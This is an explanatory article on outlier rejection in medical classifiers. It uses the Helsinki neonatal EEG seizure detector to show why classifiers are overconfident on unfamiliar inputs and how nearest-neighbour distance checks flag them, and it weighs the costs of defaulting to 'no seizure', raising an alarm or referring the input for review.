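# Outlier rejection in clinical AI: detecting unfamiliar inputs and defaulting to a safe decision

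## Why a medical classifier needs to recognise unfamiliar inputs

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into categories. In medicine, the input might be a blood panel or a stretch of brain recording, and the categories might be "disease" and "no disease". Most classifiers answer every time. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of programs that can decline to answer, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out that always answering makes classifiers useful for automation but also risky, since some inputs look nothing like the training examples.

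Outlier rejection is a safeguard for unfamiliar inputs. An outlier is an input outside the range of the training data, also called "out-of-distribution" in the research literature. An outlier detector checks whether each input is familiar enough for the system to use the classifier's answer. If it isn't, the system discards that answer and gives a fixed, cautious output called the safe default, such as "no seizure", "indeterminate" or a referral to a clinician.

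One system built this way is Helsinki University Hospital's seizure detector for newborn babies, which is a good example because its parts are simple enough to follow.

### Newborn seizures and the Helsinki detector

Seizures in newborns commonly follow a lack of oxygen, bleeding, infection or stroke. Temko, Thomas and colleagues (2011), in *EEG-based neonatal seizure detection with Support Vector Machines*, cite a rate of around 3 per 1,000 babies, which they think is too low. Only about a third of seizures show any outward sign, and staff document about a tenth. Untreated seizures can cause brain damage and sometimes death. The only method that picks up all of them is the electroencephalogram, or EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Reading an EEG takes an expert, and most neonatal units don't have one available around the clock, so there is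 interest in using software to detect seizures.

The Helsinki detector, which Tapani, Nevalainen and colleagues (2022) describe in *Validating an SVM-based neonatal seizure detection algorithm*, cuts the recording into 16-second epochs and reduces each to 22 numerical features. Daly, Lightbody and Temko (2024), in *Analysis of the impact of deep learning know-how and data*, explain that many of the features in this family of detector measure the repetition of spikes and rhythms over time, which is typical of a seizure. A support vector machine (SVM), a kind of classifier, turns the 22 features into a score. After smoothing over time, a threshold on that score separates "seizure" from "no seizure". The training data came from 79 babies, 39 of whom had seizures that three experts agreed on, with 460 seizures in all.

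### How a boundary comes to cover empty space

Each epoch is described by 22 features, which makes it a point in a 22-dimensional space. A simpler example uses only two features, amplitude and rhythmicity, in made-up units. In this example, the ordinary epochs in the training data cluster around (2, 2) and the seizure epochs around (6, 6). Training the SVM finds the boundary that separates the two clusters with the widest margin, which here is the line where amplitude plus rhythmicity equals 8.

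That line has no ends. It divides the whole plane in two, including all the places where there was never a single training example.

The score of a new epoch is its position relative to the line, which in this sketch is amplitude + rhythmicity − 8. A typical seizure scores 4 and a typical ordinary epoch scores −4. Many systems then convert the score into a probability with an S-shaped curve. Temko and colleagues use

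P(seizure) = 1 / (1 + exp(A·f + B)),

where f is the score and the training data determine A and B. With A = −1 and B = 0, the typical seizure gets a probability of 0.98 and the typical ordinary epoch 0.02, which seems reasonable. Now let an electrode work loose and produce a huge, mostly shapeless signal at (30, 3). Its score is 25, so its probability of being a seizure is above 0.9999999999. The least seizure-like thing in the example gets the most confident seizure verdict, simply because it is a long way from the line and happens to be on the wrong side.

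Real detectors often use a curved boundary, which changes the details. The SVM of Temko and colleagues uses a Gaussian kernel, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical points and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart. The score becomes

f(x) = Σ yᵢ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b.

The classifier compares the new input x with each stored training example xᵢ, counting the similarity K as positive for a seizure example (yᵢ = 1) and negative for an ordinary one (yᵢ = −1). It weights each similarity by the example's importance αᵢ, adds them up, and then adds a constant b. *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* (Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues, 2016) shows that far from the data every similarity goes to zero, leaving only b. Confidence no longer rises with distance, as it did with the straight line, but every remote input gets the same answer. If b is positive, that answer is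 "seizure" over an unlimited region of the feature space. Both signs occur in practice, because b depends on the training data. Whether a loose electrode sets off an alarm can therefore depend on the sign of b, which was not chosen to handle such inputs.

Neural networks have the same problem, which matters because seizure detection has been moving towards them. Hogan, Mathieson and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling convolutional neural networks achieves expert-level seizure detection in neonatal EEG*, report performance on a par with human experts. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, explain how the problem arises in ReLU networks, a very common type. These networks divide the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region the score for every class is a linear function of the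 input. As an input moves further in almost any direction, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. One class's score then pulls further and further ahead of the others, and the confidence approaches 100%.

However, the proof requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues partly remedy the overconfidence by training the network on noise as well as real data and penalising confident answers on the noise. In their image experiments, this lowered confidence on both noise and unrelated pictures. This method requires retraining the classifier, whereas a separate outlier detector can leave it unchanged.

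### Ambiguity and unfamiliarity

A classifier's answer can be doubtful for two different reasons. The input may be ambiguous, meaning it lies where two known classes meet or overlap, or it may be unfamiliar, meaning it lies far from the examples of either class.

Newborn EEG is often ambiguous. In *Interobserver agreement for neonatal seizure detection using multichannel EEG*, three experts read recordings from 70 babies. They agreed that 33 babies had seizures and 28 had none, but disagreed about the other nine, most of whom had little seizure activity in total. Disagreement was also more likely when a seizure lasted under 30 seconds. If a detector is uncertain about a 12-second burst of rhythmic activity, experts may be too. More training data won't necessarily resolve this kind of uncertainty, as Hendrickx and colleagues note, because the same features can go with either label. When an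 input is unfamiliar, though, the problem may be that the training data lacked similar examples, and adding them could help.

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer is an old one, and it began with ambiguity. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for trading errors against rejections. Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, gives it in this form: reject the input x if

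P(class | x) < 1 − t for every class.

With t = 0.1, the system answers only when its most probable class reaches 90%. For any given error rate, no other rule rejects fewer inputs. The best value of t is also easy to state: it is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. If asking a clinician costs a tenth as much as a wrong answer, t should be 0.1. (With two classes the larger probability is never below 50%, so a t above 0.5 would reject nothing.)

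All of this assumes that the list of classes is complete and that their probabilities are known. In 1993 Dubuisson and Masson dropped the first assumption. They named Chow's version "ambiguity reject" and added a "distance reject" for inputs too far from the training examples to belong to any known class. Later work uses other terms for the same distinction. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), for example, calls distance reject "novelty rejection".

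Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999) later applied distance rejection to cars in *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*. They had training data from a fresh converter and a worn-out one but none from the stages in between, because ageing more converters on a test bench cost too much. Their rule rejects an input when the overall density of training data around it, f(x), falls below a threshold.

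Why can't a confidence score do this job as well? Bayes' rule gives the reason. The probability of a class given the input is

P(class | x) = f(x | class) · P(class) / f(x),

and the division by f(x) removes the very quantity that the distance rule needs. Suppose seizures and ordinary epochs are equally common, and that at some point the density of seizure examples is 0.09 and that of ordinary examples 0.01. The probability of a seizure is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01), or 90%. Now move to a remote point where both densities are a hundred thousand times smaller. The probability is still 90%. The score answers the question "which of these two is it more like?", and that question has an answer even when the input is like neither.

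Dalitz points out that class probabilities must add up to one, which leaves no probability for an input that belongs to none of the classes. A developer cannot solve this by adding a class called "unknown", because there is no representative sample of unknown inputs to learn from.

A confidence score catches some outliers. If the constant b in a Gaussian-kernel SVM happens to give remote inputs a confidence near 50%, Chow's rule will reject them. Hein and colleagues prove a similar result for radial basis function networks, which also work by similarity to stored examples and give all classes nearly equal probabilities far from their data. But Dalitz regards such rejections as generally a random side effect, and a hospital would be unwise to rely on them.

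The usual approach is to check separately whether an input is familiar. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a "separated rejector", a filter that compares the input with the training data and ignores the classifier's output. Developers can add one to any existing classifier, and it is easy to see why the system did or didn't answer. However, the filter doesn't learn from the classifier's mistakes, so it is little use for catching ambiguous inputs. A system may well need one check for unfamiliar inputs and another for ambiguous ones.

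### Where unfamiliar clinical inputs come from

Equipment trouble is the obvious source of unfamiliar inputs. Temko and colleagues reviewed 277 false alarms from their own seizure detector, which had no separate step for removing artefacts (signals that don't come from the brain). Detached electrodes caused more of these false alarms than any other artefact. One electrode stayed off for more than three hours and caused over ten false detections. Handling the baby also produced high-amplitude bursts that the detector classified as seizures.

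Not every artefact is an outlier, though. The same detector misclassified a baby's breathing as a seizure for three and a half minutes, because breathing is also rhythmic. Such a signal may lie among real seizures in feature space, in which case a distance check would not flag it.

Blood tests can also produce unfamiliar inputs. *Assessing Model Applicability*, a tutorial for clinical laboratories, lists measurement errors, labelling errors and mishaps before the analysis as sources of outliers. Its example is a panel with a glucose of 1,500 and a sodium of 83, compared with about 140 in a healthy adult. Every result except the glucose is low, which is roughly the pattern that contamination from a glucose drip would produce. Software can create outliers too if it replaces a missing result with a zero or an average, because the panel may then have a combination of values that no patient has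 ever had.

A classifier can also encounter patients whom its training data did not cover. Rare neurological conditions can produce EEG patterns that are missing from a modest training set, which is one reason Tapani and colleagues give for adding an outlier detector. A new patient group can produce unfamiliar patterns in many patients at once. Tapani and colleagues tested the Helsinki system on 28 more babies, 25 of whom had had a stroke, a condition with few examples in the training set.

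The new recordings also differed from the training recordings, which used 19 electrodes and typically lasted a little over an hour. The new ones used four electrodes and typically ran for more than three days, long enough for babies to start recovering and for normal sleep patterns to appear. In epochs without seizures, one measure of signal energy had a median of 69.9 in the new recordings and 39.2 in the training recordings. A recovering baby can therefore produce outliers, even without a fault or a rare disease.

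Moving a detector to another hospital can also change its inputs. Daly and colleagues list differences in the type of electrode, how staff attach it, the filters in the recording equipment and the sampling rate. They add that experts at different sites label seizures differently, but checking the inputs won't reveal that. How much a given change matters is hard to predict. *Validation of an automated seizure detection procedure for multi channel neonatal EEG* reports that an SVM-based detector agreed strongly with experts for most patients when it used nine electrodes instead of nineteen. A classifier may still be right about an unfamiliar input, but its past accuracy is poor evidence about that answer.

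### Counting the errors

To judge whether rejection helps, researchers count how often the system's output matches expert labels. Here is an invented example with 10,000 epochs of 16 seconds each, about 44 hours of EEG in total.

| | Expert marks a seizure | Expert marks no seizure |
|---|---|---|
| System raises an alarm | 160 (correct detections) | 98 (false alarms) |
| System raises no alarm | 40 (missed detections) | 9,702 (correct silences) |

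A missed detection is a case of the disease or event for which the whole system raises no alarm, and a false alarm is one raised when the disease or event is absent. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system catches, here 160 out of 200, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases for which it raises no alarm, here 9,702 out of 9,800, or 99%. Seizures are rare, so even a 1% error rate on the non-cases produces 98 false alarms, which is 38% of the 258 alarms raised. This is why seizure researchers also report false detections per hour.

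Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the alarm threshold. Lowering it raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds in one number, from 0.5 for chance to 1.0 for perfect separation. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen seizure epoch scores higher than a randomly chosen non-seizure one. Tapani and colleagues warn that AUROC doesn't establish whether a detector is good enough. Neither AUROC nor sensitivity can be calculated for a baby with no seizures.

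The table also shows the possible effects of using "no seizure" as the safe default. Rejecting an epoch that would have raised an alarm moves it from the top row to the bottom row of the same column. This removes a false alarm if the epoch is in the right-hand column, but turns a correct detection into a missed one if it is in the left-hand column.

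## Choosing the output for a rejected input

After the outlier detector rejects an input, the system still has to output something. Developers have five main options, which differ in who does the extra work and in what happens if the input came from a sick patient.

The system can report the negative class, such as "no seizure", which requires no action. It can report "indeterminate", as a sepsis predictor covered later does, so the user knows it made no prediction. It can ask for a new measurement, which makes sense when the problem is a loose electrode or a blurred photograph and the patient is still there. It can pass the input to a clinician. Or it can raise the alarm and treat the patient as sick until someone checks.

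Developers can also combine these options. A system might stay silent about one rejected epoch but call a nurse after an hour of rejected epochs. The system's action and its message to the user are also separate choices, so a device can refrain from acting and still clearly indicate that it has no answer.

### Why the Helsinki detector answers "no seizure"

Tapani and colleagues label every outlier "no seizure" because they follow the principle of *primum non nocere*, "first, do no harm".

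The label given to a rejected input does not always determine whether the alarm sounds. The detector scores each EEG channel separately, removes the outliers, averages each channel over time, and then takes the highest value across channels. The four-electrode recordings have three channels, each measuring the difference between two electrodes. If the left frontal electrode comes loose, it spoils only one channel, and a seizure on either of the others can still set off the alarm. A brief rejection in the middle of a long seizure may also have little effect on the average.

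Still, "first, do no harm" favours raising no alarm only under three conditions, which the paper mostly leaves unstated. Rejected epochs must be mostly artefact, with few seizures among them. A false alarm must do real harm, which here means a baby getting drugs it doesn't need. Someone must also be monitoring the baby by other means, because an untreated seizure can do harm too.

### A rule for comparing the options

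A little arithmetic makes these conditions easier to compare. Let p be the share of rejected inputs that are true cases of the disease, C_miss the cost of a missed detection and C_false the cost of a false alarm. A system that always gives the negative answer pays C_miss for every true case, which averages p × C_miss per rejected input. A system that always raises the alarm pays C_false for everyone else, or (1 − p) × C_false. The negative default is cheaper when

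p × C_miss < (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

p < C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

The limit depends only on the ratio of C_miss to C_false. Suppose a missed seizure is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so C_miss is 10 and C_false is 1. The limit is then 1/11, or about 9%. If 5% of rejected inputs are real seizures, the expected loss per rejected input is 0.5 with the negative default and 0.95 with the alarm, so the negative default is better.

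Review by a clinician is a third option, and its cost depends on who is available. The table uses the same two costs (all the numbers are invented) and assumes for now that the reviewer is always right.

| Share of true seizures (p) | Cost of a review | "No seizure" | Alarm | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 (staff at hand) | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.20 | Review |
| 5% | 0.8 (at night, say) | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | "No seizure" |
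| 15% | 0.8 | 1.50 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Review |
| 30% | 0.8 | 3.00 | 0.70 | 0.80 | Alarm |

Reviewers make mistakes, which raises the expected loss from asking for a review. In the top row, a reviewer who misses 30% of the seizures adds 0.05 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.15, for a total of 0.35, which is still less than the loss from staying silent. A reviewer who misses 60% brings the total to 0.5, so asking for a review is no better than staying silent.

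This rule finds the best fixed answer for rejected inputs, but that answer may still be worse than the classifier's own output. Suppose 1,000 epochs are rejected, 50 of them seizures, with a loss of 10 for each missed seizure and 1 for each false alarm. Labelling them all "no seizure" gives a loss of 50 × 10 = 500. If the classifier would have raised 200 alarms and caught 40 of the seizures, its 160 false alarms and 10 misses would have given a loss of only 260, so rejecting these epochs made things worse. If it would instead have raised the alarm on 70% of the seizures and 70% of the other epochs, which is no better than guessing, its loss would have been 665 + 150 = 815, and the fixed answer would have been better. A fixed default is therefore justified only if the classifier does badly on unfamiliar inputs, which a developer has to check.

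### How often a rejected epoch hides a seizure

For a randomly chosen epoch of newborn EEG, p is well below the 9% limit in the example. *A machine-learning algorithm for neonatal seizure recognition* (Pavel, Rennie and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial of another seizure detector, ANSeR, in eight neonatal centres. Experts confirmed seizures in 659 of the 13,827 hours of EEG, or just under 5%. The share of 16-second epochs with seizures would be lower still, because even in the worst hour a typical baby with seizures spent only about 13 minutes having them.

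Rejected epochs are not a random sample, though, and Tapani and colleagues don't report how many of theirs contained seizures. The share could be lower than average if loose electrodes caused most of the rejections. It could also be higher, because a rare neurological condition that produces strange EEG may well produce seizures too. A hospital could find out by having experts read a few hundred of its rejected epochs.

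Artefact and seizures can also occur together, so a noisy signal is not evidence that the baby is well. In *Validation of an automated seizure detection algorithm for term neonates* (Mathieson, Stevenson and colleagues, 2016), breathing and pulse artefacts caused high false alarm rates in two babies, both of whom also had real seizures.

Whether "no seizure" is likely to be correct depends heavily on the length of time it covers. *Effect of Treatment of Clinical Seizures vs Electrographic Seizures* (Hunt, Liley and colleagues, 2021), a trial of newborns at high risk, had no usable recording for 38 of 212 babies because of poor electrode contact or interference from nearby equipment. Among the babies with readable recordings, 84% had seizures, and there is no obvious reason to expect a much lower rate in the others. "This baby has no seizures" would therefore probably have been wrong for most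 of those 38. But the typical total was only 10 to 14 minutes of seizure, in recordings planned to last up to five days, so "no seizure in these 16 seconds" would nearly always have been right. The Helsinki rule outputs the second kind of statement, but a nurse looking at a quiet screen may conclude that the baby has no seizures.

### Harm from treating and harm from waiting

The harm from a false alarm depends largely on the drugs. Phenobarbital, the usual first choice, can depress a newborn's breathing and impair the heart, according to *Ganaxolone*, an article on a possible newer treatment. The article also reports that more than half of babies keep having seizures despite the standard drugs. In a 2020 trial summarized by JournalFeed, however, 24 of 30 babies on phenobarbital were free of seizures for 24 hours, compared with 15 of 53 on levetiracetam, a newer drug. Phenobarbital had worse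 side effects, mainly low blood pressure, slowed breathing and sedation.

Antiseizure drugs may also harm the developing brain. *Treating Seizures after Hypoxic-Ischemic Encephalopathy* describes experiments in which newborn macaques received phenobarbital followed by hours of midazolam, and brain cells died over wide areas. In week-old rats, several common antiseizure drugs did similar damage at blood levels like those doctors aim for in babies, and higher doses did more damage.

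There is less evidence from babies. Hunt and colleagues put an EEG monitor on every baby in their trial. In one group, doctors could see the screen and treated the seizures it showed as well as those they could see in the baby. In the other, they covered the screen and treated only the seizures they could see in the baby. At two years, 38 of 86 children in the group with visible screens had died or had a disability (44%), compared with 27 of 86 in the other (31%). Survivors in the visible-screen group also scored about 6.5 points lower on a cognitive test.

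This is only weak evidence against treatment. The confidence interval for the odds of death or disability ran from slightly reduced to about three and a half times as high. The researchers planned to enroll 600 babies but stopped at 212. Treatment also didn't differ much between the groups, since 86% of babies with a visible screen and 69% of those with a covered one got antiseizure drugs. The extra treatment didn't measurably reduce seizure time, so we can learn little from the trial about what would happen if the drugs worked better.

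A false alarm does this kind of harm only if it leads to a prescription. Many babies get unnecessary drugs even when no software is involved. *Neonatal Seizure Management* (Pavel, Rennie and colleagues, 2022) combined two European studies, in which 115 of the 318 babies with no seizures on EEG received antiseizure drugs, half of them only before monitoring began. The ANSeR trial tested the algorithm's effect more directly. Among babies without seizures, 10.4% of those monitored with the algorithm got at least one unneeded drug, compared with 4.3% of those monitored without it. The difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval just includes zero, but it is in the direction the Helsinki group worries about.

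Leaving seizures untreated, on the other hand, can also cause harm. *Seizure burden and neurodevelopmental outcome in neonates with hypoxic–ischemic encephalopathy* (Kharoshankaya, Stevenson and colleagues, 2016) reports on 47 newborns with brain injury from lack of oxygen. Those who had more than 40 minutes of seizures in total had over nine times the odds of death, disability or another abnormal result, although having seizures at all was not significantly linked to a poor outcome. Part of the increase arises because worse injuries cause more seizures. After adjustment for the severity of the injury on EEG, the odds were still nearly five times as high, though with so few babies the true figure could be anywhere from almost no increase to more than twentyfold.

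Delaying treatment also seems to matter. In the 2022 analysis, babies who got a drug within an hour of their first seizure had a median of 36 minutes of seizures over the first 24 hours, compared with 75 minutes for those who waited more than two hours. The comparison included only 69 babies, and they were not randomly assigned to early or late treatment. *Relationship of Neonatal Seizure Burden Before Treatment and Response* (2024) notes that earlier findings are mixed on whether a higher seizure burden makes drugs less effective.

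Heavy seizures in newborns are associated with bad outcomes, yet treating them more aggressively doesn't seem to help. Pavlidis, De Liso and colleagues (2026) call this a paradox in *Neonatal status epilepticus* and do not resolve it. Seizures that resist treatment may simply be a sign of a badly injured brain, or the seizures may do damage that current drugs are too weak or too toxic to prevent. An earlier trial of 72 newborns, which Hunt and colleagues discuss, reduced seizure time by treating seizures detected on EEG but found no difference in developmental scores.

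The clinical evidence doesn't support a confident value for C_miss, whether 10 or any other, but it does suggest that C_miss varies between epochs. One missed 16-second epoch probably matters very little. Forty minutes of seizure is 150 epochs, and a detector that labelled all of them "no seizure" could hide a clinically important problem. That is a reason to output "no seizure" when rejections are scattered and something else, such as a call for review, when they come in long runs.

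### Who else is watching

A missed detection does less harm if a nurse or doctor notices the seizure anyway. In the ANSeR trial, staff who had continuous EEG but no algorithm identified 34 of the 38 babies with seizures (89%), but recognised only 177 of the 391 hours that contained a seizure (45%). At weekends they recognised 22 of 60 (37%). With the algorithm, staff recognised 66% of these hours overall and 73% at weekends.

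These hospitals had experience with newborn EEG. Without an EEG, bedside judgement is a poor backup. In an earlier study that Mathieson and colleagues cite, EEG confirmed only 48 of the 177 events that staff suspected were seizures. Even with an EEG, some seizures are easy to overlook. In *Characterisation of neonatal seizures and their treatment using continuous EEG monitoring*, 14 of the 75 babies with seizures got no drug during monitoring. Nearly all their seizures were low in amplitude and barely showed on the compressed trace that many units use for a quick check.

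This complicates the cost rule. In the table, the negative default had the lowest cost when the cost of review was high, for example at night. But when reviewers are hard to find, there may also be nobody else to catch the seizure, which raises C_miss. If C_miss goes from 10 to 20 when the unit is short of staff, the negative default has the highest cost per rejected input, at 1.0, compared with 0.95 for the alarm and 0.8 for review. A hospital should therefore check who is covering for its experts at night before it chooses "no seizure" as the default for those hours.

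### Defibrillators and eye screening

The balance of harms is different for an automated external defibrillator, which reads the heart's rhythm through pads on the chest and determines whether an electric shock is needed. People attach it to someone who has collapsed and has no pulse, so the patient is far more likely to need a shock than a random EEG epoch is to contain a seizure. Failing to shock a patient who needs it is also the worse error. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2018) for one range of defibrillators lists the possible harms in order of seriousness, with failing to identify a rhythm that needs a shock first and wrongly shocking a heart that is still pumping seventh.

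When movement swamps the heart signal, the defibrillators that Philips (2017) describes interrupt the analysis, announce the interruption and tell the rescuer to stop all motion or stop touching the patient. This is a better option than shocking when in doubt, because a few seconds of stillness may make the signal readable. Shocking without a readable signal would be especially unwise here, since the interference may be coming from a rescuer whose hands are on the patient's chest.

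Taking a new measurement can also do harm, because it requires a pause in chest compressions. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* (2026) gives the length of this pause as 8 to 20 seconds. It cites a fall in survival of 10–12% for each minute that the shock is delayed without compressions, and 3–4% with them. At the higher rate, a 20-second pause would lower survival by around 3 or 4%, which is why manufacturers have been working on devices that analyse the rhythm during compressions. Even these devices need a second reading with compressions paused in 30–100% of cases, according to *Optimization of End-to-End Convolutional Neural Networks*. Philips also warns that its device can't detect all the interference from compressions, so it may sometimes analyse a corrupted signal as if it were clean.

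Screening for diabetic retinopathy usually has the opposite default. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina from diabetes, which can cause blindness and often has no early symptoms. If a photograph of the retina is too poor to grade, the usual practice is to refer the patient to an eye specialist. Without a referral, nobody monitors the eye until the next screening, which may be a year away, and lost sight may not come back. An unnecessary referral does little medical harm. C_miss is therefore high and C_false is low, so labeling an ungradable photograph "no retinopathy" would be hard to defend.

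Referral can burden the patient, however. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, observed a Google system in eleven clinics in Thailand. In the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 images as ungradable, often because nurses took the photographs in rooms they couldn't darken. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another site on another day, even when the nurse could read the photograph and saw nothing wrong with it. This was hard on people who lived far away or would lose a day's work, and some nurses discouraged patients from taking part.

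The default was sensible for each patient but worked badly overall because one image in five triggered it. A single false referral may be a small burden, but the total burden also depends on how many there are. Darkening the room was probably the easiest improvement, since it would have produced better photographs and so fewer rejections.

### When silence looks like good news

Neither the defibrillator nor the Helsinki detector acts on a signal it can't read, but only the defibrillator reports the problem. In the Helsinki scheme, a rejected epoch gets the same label as one classified as normal. A doctor who sees "no seizure" for three hours can't tell whether the baby had no seizures or an electrode fell off at the start.

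This is the main objection to a silent negative, and it applies to more than individual alarms. Doctors also use these detectors to estimate how many minutes of seizure a baby has each hour, and that estimate can influence treatment. Suppose the detector finds 7 minutes of seizure in one half-hour and rejects the other half-hour as unreadable. If it counts the rejected half as free of seizures, it reports 7 minutes for the hour, well below the 13 minutes that Kharoshankaya and colleagues linked to poor outcomes. If the rejected half contained as much seizure as the readable half, the true total is 14 minutes, which is above that level.

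Staff also lose the chance to fix the problem if the system rejects an input without telling them. The Helsinki system discards epochs that the EEG monitor has marked "bad electrode", along with those the system itself identifies as outliers. A nurse who knew about the electrode could reattach it, and the next hour of recording would be usable.

But flags create work for staff. With 16-second epochs there are 225 in an hour, so even a 5% rejection rate means about 11 flags an hour for each baby, and more than 110 across a ward of ten. Most would concern a few seconds of movement that nobody can do anything about. The ANSeR researchers faced a similar problem when they set their alarm threshold. In earlier testing, the more sensitive end of their range detected 75% of seizures with 0.36 false alarms an hour, and the less sensitive end detected about 53% with only 0.04. They chose the less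 sensitive setting because frequent false alarms might make staff lose confidence in the device and silence it altogether. Staff could learn to ignore frequent rejection flags in the same way.

The workload argument is a good reason not to sound an alarm for every rejected epoch, but a much weaker reason not to show the rejection at all. A monitor could silently shade the rejected stretches grey and show what share of the last hour it could analyse. It could alert a nurse only when a channel has been unreadable for, say, ten minutes, when the cause is more likely to be something a nurse can fix. This would keep the Helsinki group's protection against false seizure alarms and let a doctor see which of the quiet hours the detector had examined.

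## Measuring distance to the nearest training examples

An outlier detector must measure how closely a new input resembles the training data. The Helsinki detector finds the training epochs most similar to the new epoch and measures their distance from it.

The idea predates its use in medicine. *Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets* (2000) proposed ranking the records in a database by distance to their k-th nearest neighbour, where the user chooses k, and treating those with the largest distances as outliers. A clinical system measures the distance from each new input to its k-th nearest neighbour in a fixed set of training examples.

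### The procedure step by step

The developer prepares the comparison before the system goes into use:

1. Choose the features that describe each input.
2. Put the features on a common scale. The usual formula is z = (x − m) / s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that feature in the training data.
3. Store the scaled features of every training example.

The system then repeats five steps for each new input:

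4. Scale the input's features with the same m and s.
5. Calculate the Euclidean (straight-line) distance from the input x to every stored example xᵢ. With p features, this is d(x, xᵢ) = √[(x₁ − xᵢ₁)² + (x₂ − xᵢ₂)² + … + (xₚ − xᵢₚ)²].
6. Sort the distances from smallest to largest: d₍₁₎ ≤ d₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ d₍ₙ₎.
7. Take either the k-th distance, S(x) = d₍ₖ₎, or the mean of the k smallest, S(x) = (d₍₁₎ + … + d₍ₖ₎) / k.
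8. Reject the input if S(x) is above the limit.

Both versions of step 7 are in use. *Catalyst* (2026) describes the method using the mean distance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) uses the k-th distance and reports that the mean worked about equally well on photographs.

The Helsinki detector uses a standard function in the programming environment Matlab to run the search and return the distances in ascending order. With 50,000 stored epochs and 22 features, each new epoch requires about 1.1 million squared differences. An ordinary computer can compute these in far less than the 16 seconds before the next epoch arrives.

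### A worked example

Suppose there are two features on a common scale and four training examples at the corners of a square: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). For each new input, we measure the mean distance to its three nearest training examples (k = 3).

The training example at (0, 0) is 1 away from two of the others and √2 (about 1.41) from the one diagonally opposite. Its score is (1 + 1 + 1.41) / 3 = 1.14. The other three corners have the same score because the square is symmetrical.

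Now a new input arrives at (4, 3).

| Training example | Distance from (4, 3) |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | √13 = 3.61 |
| (1, 0) | √18 = 4.24 |
| (0, 1) | √20 = 4.47 |
| (0, 0) | √25 = 5.00 |

The three smallest distances average 4.11, more than three times the score of any training example. With a limit of 1.5, the system rejects the input. Using the k-th distance instead gives the same result, since it is 4.47 for the new input and 1.41 for each corner. An input in the middle of the square, at (0.5, 0.5), is 0.71 from all four corners, so the system accepts it.

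Developers often use the training scores to set the limit, and a common mistake is to count each training example as its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero. The score of each corner then becomes (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. A developer who sets the limit at the highest training score would choose 0.67, and the system would reject (0.5, 0.5), the most central input possible. With k = 1, every training score is zero, so the system rejects everything except exact copies of its training data.

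The *Nearest Neighbors* documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, shows these zero distances when the user searches the training set with its own points. If the user supplies no search points, scikit-learn does not count an example as its own neighbour.

EEG has a less obvious version of the same problem. Two epochs recorded a minute apart from the same baby may be nearly identical, so a training epoch can have several very close neighbours that an epoch from a new baby won't have. To avoid setting the limit too low, a developer can compare each training epoch only with epochs from other babies.

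### Choosing k

If k is too small, a single bad training example can make an outlier look familiar. For example, an unnoticed loose electrode might produce a fifth training example at (4, 4), which is only 1 away from the input at (4, 3). With k = 1 and a limit of 1.5, the system accepts that input. With k = 3, the nearest distances are 1, 3.61 and 4.24, whose mean is 2.95, so the system still rejects it. The bad example lowers the mean from 4.11 to 2.95, but the k-th distance only from 4.47 to 4.24. The k-th distance is therefore safer when the training data may contain a few stray examples.

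The distance check ignores labels, so an electrode artefact in the training data makes similar artefacts look familiar even if experts correctly marked it "no seizure". *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a related failure in image classifiers, where extreme training examples cause subtle outliers to score like familiar images.

In EEG, bad examples also tend to come in groups. An electrode that is loose for ten minutes produces 37 full epochs, which may all be alike, so a k of 3 or even 30 gives little protection. A developer could count at most one neighbour from each baby, so one bad recording would contribute only one close match.

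A large k causes the opposite problem. Suppose one baby in the training data has a rare metabolic disorder and contributes 20 unusual epochs. If k is 50, each epoch from a second baby with the same disorder has at most 20 close neighbours, and its 50th nearest neighbour is in the main body of the data. The system therefore rejects the second baby's epochs even though the training data contained good examples of the disorder. When the system uses the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, k should be no larger than the number of examples in the smallest group the system is meant to accept.

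These two requirements can conflict. A distance check may not distinguish twenty epochs from a loose electrode from twenty epochs from a rare disorder, since both are small clusters far from everything else. Counting only one neighbour per baby would exclude both clusters. An expert has to look at the recordings and remove the artefacts, after which a smaller k is safer.

The best k also depends on how many examples the system stores. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 with 50,000 training images. With ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, their best k was 1,000, but it fell to 10 when they kept a random 1% of the images. This is reasonable because keeping 1% of the images leaves about 1% as many neighbours within any given distance.

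The choice of k sometimes makes little difference. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tried values of 1, 10 and 100 on radar images. For one of their networks, after training on simulated images, the detector rejected 30%, 27% and 25% of a set of real ones, respectively. Tapani and colleagues tuned k on their training data but don't report the value they chose. Their paper illustrates the method with three neighbours, but in a simplified sketch with two features.

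### Units, overlapping features and too many features

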